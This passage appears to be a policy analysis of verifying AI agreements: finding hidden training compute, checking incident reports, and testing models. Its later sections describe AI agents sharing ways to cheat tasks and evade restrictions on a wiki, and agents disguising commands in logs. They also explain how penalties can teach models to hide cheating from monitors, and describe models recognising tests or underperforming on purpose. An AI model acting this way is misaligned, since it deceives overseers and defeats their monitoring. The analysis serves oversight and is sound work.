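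If the 3,200 chips are still in the developer's declared data centres, inspectors can pick chips at random and check what each has been doing. Checking 50 gives them about an 80% chance of finding at least one that worked on the hidden run, and checking 92 gives a 95% chance. These figures assume they recognise the hidden work whenever they check a chip that did it. If they recognise it only half the time, 50 checks give them a 56% chance. They also have to draw from the whole inventory, because chips in the same rack usually work on the same job and checking 50 from one rack is little better than checking one.

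Inspectors have no chance of finding chips at an undeclared site, however many listed chips they check, because the chips at that site are not on the list.

Whether 80% is enough depends on what happens to a developer that gets caught. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a standard result from the theory of inspections that cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). With an 80% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least a quarter of the developer's expected gain to deter cheating. A fine may not deter a developer that expects the model to give it a decisive lead.

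A developer willing to train for two years would need fewer chips. About 400 would be enough, which is 0.4% of the inventory, and inspectors would have to check about 750 chips for a 95% chance of finding one of them.

The developer might not need to set aside any chips. At full speed, its 100,000 chips could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and the hidden run is only 1.3% of that. If the developer reports that it achieved 40% of full speed when it achieved 41.3%, it could fit the hidden run alongside its declared work. To detect this, inspectors would need to know, to within about one percentage point, the highest percentage of full speed that a given job can reach on given hardware. Baker and colleagues list estimating this limit among the unsolved research problems.

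### Sales records and inventories

Chips are easier to track from the factory than to find later, because few companies make them and a developer that splits its training among many buildings still has to get the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain as the main method, ahead of searching for secret data centres.

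In an inventory system, the manufacturer would report each chip's serial number and first buyer, and every later owner would report where the chip is and whether it has been sold or scrapped. Inspectors would then visit sites to check the entries. Someone should also witness the destruction of scrapped chips, because a company could otherwise report that 3,200 chips had failed and ship them elsewhere.

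No such system exists worldwide, but researchers have tried to reconstruct one from public information. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would locate more. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as those in the example could carry out about 300 hidden runs of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

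Some of the missing chips have been smuggled. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled to China. Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

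Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). That explanation suits Nvidia, but sales records do have a weakness. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller between the factory and the data centre, so the manufacturer can have a perfect record of its own sale and still not know where the chip is now.

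Despite this, most verification designs do little to address smuggling. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found that seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include ways to detect illegal trade.

Chips could also help verify their own locations. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip that responds to signals from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick response shows that the chip is close to the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device respond in its place, so the chips would need better protection against tampering than they have now.

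### Foreign clouds

A developer can also train on chips it does not own. Mollman reports that American lawmakers worry about Chinese companies gaining access to restricted hardware both remotely and through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. An inventory would not detect remote access, because every chip could be at its registered address with its lawful owner while a customer in another country used it to train a model.

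Cloud providers can address this by checking their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes rules modelled on those for banks, under which a provider verifies a customer's identity, ultimate owners, key staff and intended use of the chips. Providers already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. These records are also a good check on declared runs, since a company that rents 50,000 chips for three months should have filed a matching notice.

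Each cloud provider sees only the chips it rents out. A developer could rent 800 chips from each of four companies, through four subsidiaries, and no provider would see more than a quarter of the hidden run. A common office could add up the rentals by the customer's ultimate owner if every provider reported to it. But providers in countries outside the agreement would have no duty to report, and companies with their own clouds would be checking themselves. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed require cloud providers to check customers, and only one restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

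### Satellites and the power grid

The 3,200 chips would draw roughly 3 to 5 megawatts, depending on their cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre of that size has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

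Koopmanschap and Barten note that their limit rests on a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Active concealment makes detection harder, and in that case they don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s, including cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Few businesses draw power so steadily, since most close at night. Utilities have found similar loads before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that each drew perhaps 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

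A developer trying carefully to hide a training run would put its chips in a factory or large office and power them through the site's existing electricity meter, where the extra use is less noticeable. It could also spread the run over many such sites. Chips ordinarily exchange results so often during training that developers put them in one building. In distributed training, each site works on its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. This adds some overhead, and every site needs enough memory for the whole model.

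Parshall estimates how many random inspections a year American authorities would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, if each site had 16 chips:

| Size of hidden run | Sites needed | Inspections a year, if each host uses at least 5 times the power of the chips | Inspections a year, if chips can also hide in the largest hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
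| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

Smaller training runs take more inspections to detect because they have fewer sites to find. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Spreading a run across many sites also forces the developer to trust more people. Parshall expects 130 sites to keep one or two technicians busy full-time, and electricians and building staff might also notice the sites.

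These figures hold only if an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips, and they leave out sites that generate their own power. They also depend on honest meter readings. A government could use the method to catch a private developer on its own territory, but a government that was hiding a run could falsify or withhold the data.

### On-site inspection and interviews

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. But inspectors can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training an undeclared model or answering customers' questions.

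*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) groups ten methods by the access they require. Satellites need little or none, whereas inspections need the approval of the country under suspicion. An agreement that lets inspectors into declared sites should therefore also give them the right to visit other places where they have reason to suspect a hidden site. Otherwise a developer could carry out an undeclared run wherever inspectors may not go.

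Staff can reveal things that instruments would miss. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with personnel, and ordinary intelligence work. These can help with both declared and undeclared runs and need little preparation. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or frightened those people are. An engineer at a private company may well report a secret run, but one at a military laboratory would risk prison by doing so.

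### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors have access to a site, they need to know what its chips are doing. Most of a large company's chips may be used for inference (running finished models for customers), which a notice rule doesn't cover.

The chips' power use can help to distinguish training from inference. In training, the chips repeat the same steps for each batch of data, so their power use follows a repeating pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power going into a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A version of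 the software built to resist such disguises detected at least 99% of the training for three of the four.

That result is encouraging for one chip, but software that mislabelled 3% of 100,000 chips would get 3,000 wrong, almost as many as the hidden run uses. Repeated recordings would reduce the error, unless the software mislabelled the same program every time.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of AI training in the power use of a whole data centre. This would be far cheaper than fitting a sensor to every chip. But they used simulated power data, in which one large job dominates a background of smaller ones, so the method still needs testing at a real site.

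Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because much of the computing is inference the model runs as it attempts its tasks. A monitor that looked only for the pattern of pre-training could miss much of this training.

A verifier could instead make large training runs impractical on chips that a developer has declared for inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128 and limiting the bandwidth between groups. Text answers need little bandwidth, but the updates that chips exchange during training need a lot. The limit would have to be tight, because distributed training reduces how often the groups need to communicate.

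### Records from the network and the chips

Inspectors can't watch every chip all the time, but they can make it hard for a developer to later change its account of what the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes monitoring all the traffic in and out of a cluster. A device on the cables would record the time and a hash of the traffic, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer would keep the data. When inspectors later asked about a particular hour, the developer would have to produce data that match the hash and show that its declared work accounts for the traffic.

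Such a device stores only codes, not the model or the training data. It also needs no changes to the chips, so it is easier to add to existing data centres. But inspectors must be sure that it covers every cable, and the method doesn't work for a cluster they don't know about.

The chips could keep records too. Some already have security features that prove which software they are running, and Baker and colleagues think that logs from the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin for error. But Chinese inspectors would have to trust that American chips have no secret way of falsifying their logs, and vice versa. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

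### Rerunning part of the training

The most direct way to check a declared run is to repeat some of it. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and gives inspectors a hash of each one. Afterwards, the inspectors choose a few intervals at random. Starting from the copy saved at the beginning of each interval, they run the declared code on the declared data and check whether the result matches the next copy. Small differences are normal because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the developer and inspectors need to agree on a tolerance in advance.

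The amount of computing inspectors need depends on how often the developer saves a copy of the model. Suppose the developer divides the earlier run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 50 of them. Inspectors who rerun 10 have about a 40% chance of finding a false one. They must rerun 59 to have a 95% chance, which would occupy 5,900 chips for 90 days. With 100,000 shorter intervals and the same share of false ones, rerunning 59 would still be enough and would occupy only 59 chips for 90 days. But the developer would have to save the model every 78 seconds, which would take an enormous amount of storage. A workable rule would set an interval length between these two.

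A match shows that the developer did the training it declared, but not that it did nothing else. To check for other work, inspectors have to add up the chip time that all the confirmed work needed and compare it with the chip time the site could have supplied, which again raises the problem of estimating utilisation. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might design code or data to pass the partial rerun while hiding something.

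Inspectors need to do the rerunning on computers that both sides trust, because a developer will not send its model to a rival government's computers and the rival will not trust a result from the developer's own. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, inspect and guard, with computers that release only the result of the check. An article on Lawfare suggests that the United States and China could use this kind of private computation to check each other's compliance without revealing secrets. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything else about it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning random samples on computers with no outside connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

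| Method | Confirms a declared run? | Finds an undeclared run? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and inventories | Only that enough chips exist | Shows that chips are missing, not what they are doing | Usable now where governments can demand records |
| Cloud customer checks | Yes, against the bill | Yes, unless the developer splits its rentals or goes to a country outside the agreement | Usable now |
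| Satellites | Only that the site exists | Large sites only | Usable now |
| Grid data | Roughly | Small sites too, if the meter readings are honest | Utilities use similar methods; nobody has tried it on a hidden AI site |
| Inspections and interviews | Partly | At a declared site, or if someone talks | Usable now, with consent |
| Power monitors | Kind of work, not its content | At known sites | Laboratory tests and simulations |
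| Network monitors | Yes, with later checks | At known sites | Small pilots |
| Records from chips | Yes | At known sites | Some features exist; new ones need years |
| Rerunning | Yes | Only with full accounting of chip time | Small pilots; no neutral data centre |

### How soon this could work

Harack and colleagues, who are among the optimists, judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so within a few years with a serious effort. Devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to make enough new chips to replace a good part of the old ones. The estimate is more robust than it sounds, because they assumed that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss and that algorithms will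 improve quickly.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but expect that states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research before they can be used, but were still hopeful because a government that wants an agreement badly enough can allow more inspections in place of technology that isn't ready.

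The research has advanced a little since then. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Amodo is an engineering company that builds such tools, so it has an interest in their success. It is preparing a pilot that combines network monitors and recomputation on one rack of H200 chips, which is still far short of 100,000 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team publishes its failures as well as its successes, so its results will be more useful to a drafter than a manufacturer's demonstration.

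The most recent joint assessment is Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), which American, Chinese and other researchers published on 24 November. They divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they treat as complementary. A drafter could organize the work under these headings, with inspections and interviews under oversight, hashes and rerunning under proof, and monitors and chip features under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, more testing and the involvement of governments and companies.

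Sceptics have the stronger argument about hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous models need less compute, monitoring known chips and tracking new ones will remain feasible but finding hidden chips will not. At the sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency estimated earlier, if the model in the example needs 3,200 chips for 90 days now, the same capability would need about 540 in a year and 90 in two years. Ninety chips would fit in the 12-metre container that satellites can't distinguish from any other, and monitors that take three years to install would not yet be in place.

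This is a reason to start with the methods that already work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, a 2023 study of lessons for AI, recommends building an incomplete system first, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. The chip inventory is the most urgent part, because the longer it is delayed, the more chips somebody will have to find later.

The threshold also determines how much members can promise each other. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips and at least 30 megawatts, so a developer would struggle to hide it in one place, and spreading it out would involve many more people. A run of 10^25 FLOP could fit in a single building that looks ordinary from above. Members could reasonably claim a good chance of discovering the larger run, but they would depend mostly on chip records and informants to find the smaller one.

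## Checking that incident reports and test results are complete

Inspectors depend on incident reports and test results to learn how models have behaved since training, because even accounting for every chip used to train them wouldn't show this. The reports and results can be incomplete even when everything in them is true.

### Why no reports may not mean no incidents

A developer that files no incident reports may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or chosen not to report them. The number of reports is the number of incidents, times the share the developer notices, times the share of those it reports. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents a year, notices 80% and reports all of those, so it files eight reports. A second has 20 incidents, notices 10% and reports all of those. A third has 10, notices 80% and reports a quarter of those. The second and third each file two reports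 and so look four times safer than the first, although the second had twice as many incidents and the third had the same number.

Incident reporting is incomplete in other fields too. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) cites a 2000 review estimating that 50 to 96% of adverse events in medicine went unreported. At those rates, there are between two and 25 events for each one reported.

A case from 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret an absence of incident reports. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the web for signs of unauthorised AI agents. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that they found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German site for programmers, and traced them to OpenAI agents. The agents had used the site as a message board for about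 two months to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions.

Reuters broke the story on 4 September. Unnamed OpenAI employees told the agency that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet (Nolan, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It did not say when it had learned of the edits, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. That is a fair point about the law, since no American statute required a report and the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice were not written for this kind of event (Constantin, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026).

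The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. The public therefore can't tell whether OpenAI informed the Commission before or after the press found out. An authority could avoid this by publishing the date of every report it receives, even if the contents stay confidential.

### Other ways an incident comes to light

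A body that wants to know what is missing from developers' reports needs information that does not come from developers. In 2026 it could have come from several places:

| Source | Example from 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Hugging Face found intruders in its systems before OpenAI knew they were its own agents | They see the damage but often not the cause |
| Outside researchers | Von Arx and Byrd found the wiki edits | They can search only public traces |
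| Government testers | Britain's AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents in its own tests | They see only the models and situations they test |
| Insiders | OpenAI employees told Reuters about the wiki | They risk their jobs |
| Preserved logs | Investigators of the Hugging Face breach read the agents' transcripts | The developer holds them and could delete them |
| Attribution | Visits to the wiki came from OpenAI's network addresses | A link to a company does not show who knew |

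Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, notes that the visits came just before the activity on the wiki stopped, and concludes, partly from this, that OpenAI knew about the activity before the Hugging Face breach. The visits are good evidence that somebody at the company had found the site, but weaker evidence about what its managers had heard.

Logs are the most informative source, but agents may tamper with them. During the Hugging Face breach, the agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would audit their transcripts, and they disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined, according to Hochberg. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own monitors use. A reporting rule should require developers to store logs where agents can't write to them, and to regularly send an outside body a hash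 of each log so that nobody at the company can later edit it undetected.

A body with two independent sources can also estimate how many incidents it has missed. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose developers report 12 incidents in a year, outsiders independently find eight, and four are on both lists. Developers therefore reported half of the incidents that outsiders found. If they also reported half of all incidents, there were about 24, including eight that nobody has found. The true number is probably higher, because a conspicuous incident is likely to be on both lists and a subtle one on neither. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, but it is better than taking the developers' 12 as the total.

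### When concealment pays

Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $2 million in staff time, delays and legal exposure, and getting caught concealing one costs $10 million. Concealment then costs $1 million on average if the chance of getting caught is 10%, and $3 million if it is 30%. Concealment is cheaper than reporting when the chance is below 20%, which is the cost of reporting divided by the cost of getting caught, and more expensive when it is above 20%.

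| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Cost if caught | Concealment pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $10 million | 20% |
| A safe harbour removes most of the cost of reporting | $0.5 million | $10 million | 5% |
| The penalty quadruples | $2 million | $40 million | 5% |
| The only penalty is California's maximum fine for a first violation | $2 million | $1 million | Any level |

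The last row is the most worrying because, if reporting costs more than the fine, a developer that cares only about money would conceal the incident even if it were certain to get caught. California therefore depends on other pressures, such as lawsuits and bad publicity, to get such incidents reported.

Reputation can encourage or discourage honest reporting. Suppose news of an incident costs the developer $6 million in lost business however it gets out, and news of a cover-up costs another $12 million. Getting caught then costs $28 million in all. If the authority publishes reports immediately, reporting costs $8 million, and concealment is cheaper on average whenever the chance of detection is below 29%, a higher threshold than in the original example. If reports stay confidential, reporting still costs $2 million and the threshold falls to 7%. So reputation encourages honest reporting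 mainly when the developer can report without immediate publicity. An authority that later publishes the lessons without naming the company would keep most of this benefit.

Auditing all of a developer's incidents once one hidden incident is discovered can also deter concealment. Suppose a developer hides five incidents a year, each with a 10% chance of discovery and a cost of $10 million if exposed. Reporting all five would cost $10 million. If each discovery exposes only that incident, concealment costs $5 million on average. If the first discovery leads to an audit that exposes the other four, the developer has a 41% chance of paying $50 million, or about $20 million on average. Reporting then costs about half as much as concealment, even though the chance of discovering each incident without an audit is still 10%.

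These sums assume that the developer knows about its incidents. If it has to report only the incidents it knows about, it has a reason not to look for more, because a monitoring system that finds four a year adds $8 million in reporting costs to the price of the system. The rule should therefore set a minimum standard for monitoring and treat a serious gap in monitoring as a breach. METR's examination of OpenAI shows that outsiders can find such gaps.

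### What a safe harbour should cover

American aviation has long had a safe harbour like those GovAI recommends. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA's confidential scheme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Protection for AI developers who report incidents has to address what they fear. California's SB 53 does not fine a developer for having an incident, so a promise to waive its fines would do little to encourage reports. A developer there has more reason to fear that its report will become evidence in a lawsuit like the one the state's attorney general filed over the Hugging Face breach. A useful safe harbour would bar the report itself as evidence but let victims prove the same facts in other ways. American law already does something similar with federal accident investigators' reports,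 which cannot be used in damages suits over crashes.

The main objection to protecting developers that report incidents is that they would have less reason to prevent them. Drafters can limit this by leaving victims' legal claims intact and by refusing protection for deliberate acts or for a second failure with the same unrepaired cause. They could also protect a developer only if it reports before a victim, a tester or an employee does, much as competition law can spare the first cartel member to confess from a fine. A developer then couldn't safely wait to see whether anyone noticed.

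### When a penalty teaches a model to hide

Even an honest developer may report that it has fixed a failure when it has only made the failure harder to see. In a November 2026 paper, the evolutionary biologist Hochberg studied how this could happen. When a monitor catches a model cheating, the developer often penalises the cheating in further training. Hochberg treats this as a form of natural selection, in which cheating that the monitor misses survives.

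In the model, an AI agent faces tasks, some of which have no honest solution. On each task it can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that the task is impossible. A successful cheat earns a reward of 1, minus a small cost *k* for cheating and a further cost *c* for concealment. The monitor catches open cheating with probability *d*<sub>O</sub> and concealed cheating with a lower probability *d*<sub>K</sub>. Under a penalty, the agent loses the reward whenever the monitor catches it:

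- open cheating pays 1 − *d*<sub>O</sub> − *k*;
- concealed cheating pays 1 − *d*<sub>K</sub> − *c* − *k*.

Concealment therefore yields more than open cheating whenever *d*<sub>O</sub> − *d*<sub>K</sub> is greater than *c*. If, for illustration, *d*<sub>O</sub> is 0.9, *d*<sub>K</sub> is 0.3 and each cost is 0.05, then before the penalty open cheating yields 0.95 and concealed cheating yields 0.90, so the agent cheats openly. After the penalty, open cheating yields 0.05 and concealed cheating yields 0.60, so the agent conceals. Because giving up on an impossible task yields 0, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating to stop it.

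The penalty does deter cheating on tasks the agent is confident it can solve. If the effort of honest work takes 0.2 off the agent's payoff, it nets 0.8 on those tasks, more than the 0.60 from cheating. If a fifth of tasks are impossible and the agent knows which, it goes from cheating on every task to cheating only on that fifth. But the share of tasks the monitor flags falls from 90% to 6%, so a developer that watched only the flags would think cheating had fallen fifteenfold when it had fallen fivefold.

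In Hochberg's model, removing the reward for all cheating, for example by fixing the flaw in the test, never favours concealment. Rewarding the agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible can also work, but less reliably if the reward is added later in training. In simulations where one network learned all the tasks, late rewards had not led reports to replace concealed cheating by the end of training in about half the runs with one training method and in all the runs with another. Rewarding reports from the start prevented this in nearly all runs.

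To check whether training has stopped a model from cheating or taught it to hide the cheating, Hochberg suggests comparing the training monitor with a second monitor that was not used in training. In the example, a second monitor that caught 80% of concealed cheating would flag 16% of tasks, while the first would flag 6%, and the gap would show that cheating continued. The comparison fails if the model has learned to evade both monitors.

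The paper also reanalyses 266 published training runs in which other researchers had penalised coding models for signs of deception. Of these, 119 ended with a low deception score, but 75 of the 119 scored more than ten percentage points lower on a full set of tests than on the tests the model could see. A second check removed 52 of the 119, and 33 of the remaining 67 still had such a gap. A low deception score was therefore not enough to show good behaviour. However, very large gaps became rarer as penalties grew, from 21 of 29 runs without a penalty to 13 of 90 with the strongest. This is evidence against the simple claim that penalties make models worse, which Hochberg does not make. The paper's formulas are exact within its mathematical model, but nobody has tested whether they hold when developers train large language models.

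The paper does not show how companies respond to fines, because companies have managers who can anticipate a penalty, employees who may talk and reputations to protect, and the model has none of these. The case for safe harbours has to rest on other evidence. The paper's most useful suggestion for incident reports is that a final report should state whether the developer penalised the behaviour or removed its cause, and whether an independent monitor confirmed the result. The report should leave out details of the monitors that a model could learn to exploit.

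### Protecting insiders

SB 53 protects some employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. According to Plural Policy, it also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and lets employees who win a case recover legal fees. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025).

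Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights, but criticizes the protections overall. They cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Others must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 extends. The general law covers employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of law to the government or a superior, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Someone who knew about the German wiki might have had no protection under either law, because the incident broke no reporting law and was probably not a catastrophic risk. Neither law protects disclosures to a newspaper.

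In the EU, people who work with AI providers can report directly to the AI Office. It confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether the case is within its powers, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Until 2 August 2026, EU law did not automatically protect people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Three months is reasonable for an investigation but far too slow when an AI agent is still running outside human control, so a whistleblower channel also needs a duty officer who can treat a message as an incident report. Any person or organisation can use a separate complaint tool, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*, so it is open to victims and outside researchers.

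The Paris Declaration's promise of confidential channels is wider in one respect, because the text on Government.nl covers "employees and other relevant stakeholders", which could include contractors and outside evaluators. But the promise binds policy makers, while developers only recognise the importance of "transparent reporting lines that protect internal researchers".

### The OpenAI dismissals

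Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also described a pattern of misconduct but did not publish its specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

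The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told, only verbally, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. Wang said the company's stated reason was Wang's access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang had received this access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three deny leaking to the press. They worry that colleagues will now be afraid to raise concerns or work with outside testers.

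Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers' account comes only from them. Both accounts may also be partly true. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies for the METR investigation as it went along, so someone could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule as the company understood it.

Whoever is right, a testing condition can make such disputes less likely. Before an investigation starts, the developer and the evaluator should agree in writing on what staff may share and with whom, and on who decides unclear cases. If the developer later dismisses or reassigns the evaluator's main contact, it should have to tell the technical safety body and let an independent person review the reasons in confidence. This would protect an honest employee and a company that had good grounds for a dismissal but could not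 publish them.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A good test result means little if the developer releases a different model from the one tested. Hochberg mentions that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Meta promoted the high ranking of an experimental variant tuned for conversation, which was not the model people could download.

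A tester with access to a model's parameters can record a hash of the file it tested and compare this with the hash of the model in use. A match shows that the two files are identical, but a mismatch shows only that something changed, which could be as harmless as storing the numbers at lower precision. The model's instructions, filters and tools also affect what it does, so the record should cover those too. Dong (2026) argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and that cryptography can prove such facts to outsiders without revealing the parameters. This approach would use the same hardware-based records that could help to verify training runs.

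Testers without this access can keep a secret set of questions, ask the tested model each one many times, and later compare its answers with the public version's. If the two versions tend to answer differently on one question in ten, 30 randomly chosen questions have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University used a statistical comparison of this kind on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that did not match Meta's release. The method can't show what changed or whether the change is dangerous, but a mismatch gives testers a reason to ask the developer for an explanation or repeat the test.

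### Models that recognise a test

Testing the right model can still give a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Until 2015, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered this by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but a language model could learn something similar without anyone intending it.

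Models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413) or ordinary use (333). The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best within each company's family of closed models.

The wording of the questions could change a model's score by up to 0.08, and models were more likely to judge a transcript to be real if a Claude model had written it. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects. The scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about this unprompted or acts on it.

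Evidence about how often models recognise tests without being prompted is less consistent. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. For the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. The figures come from different evaluations, so they don't show that the problem is shrinking. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

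Tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks the people in the test aren't real, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests. It may also do badly on purpose to hide an ability. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and 2% of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 0.2% of tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests, the tester would measure a rate of 0.56%, less than a third of the rate in real tasks.

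Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks and by measuring how easily models recognise each test. With access to a model's internals, they can also try to suppress this recognition and see whether the model's behaviour changes. None of these methods guarantees that a model can't tell it is being tested, so evidence from monitoring after release is also needed. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes that when a model behaves differently in tests and in use, auditors certify how it behaved under stated conditions instead of declaring it safe.

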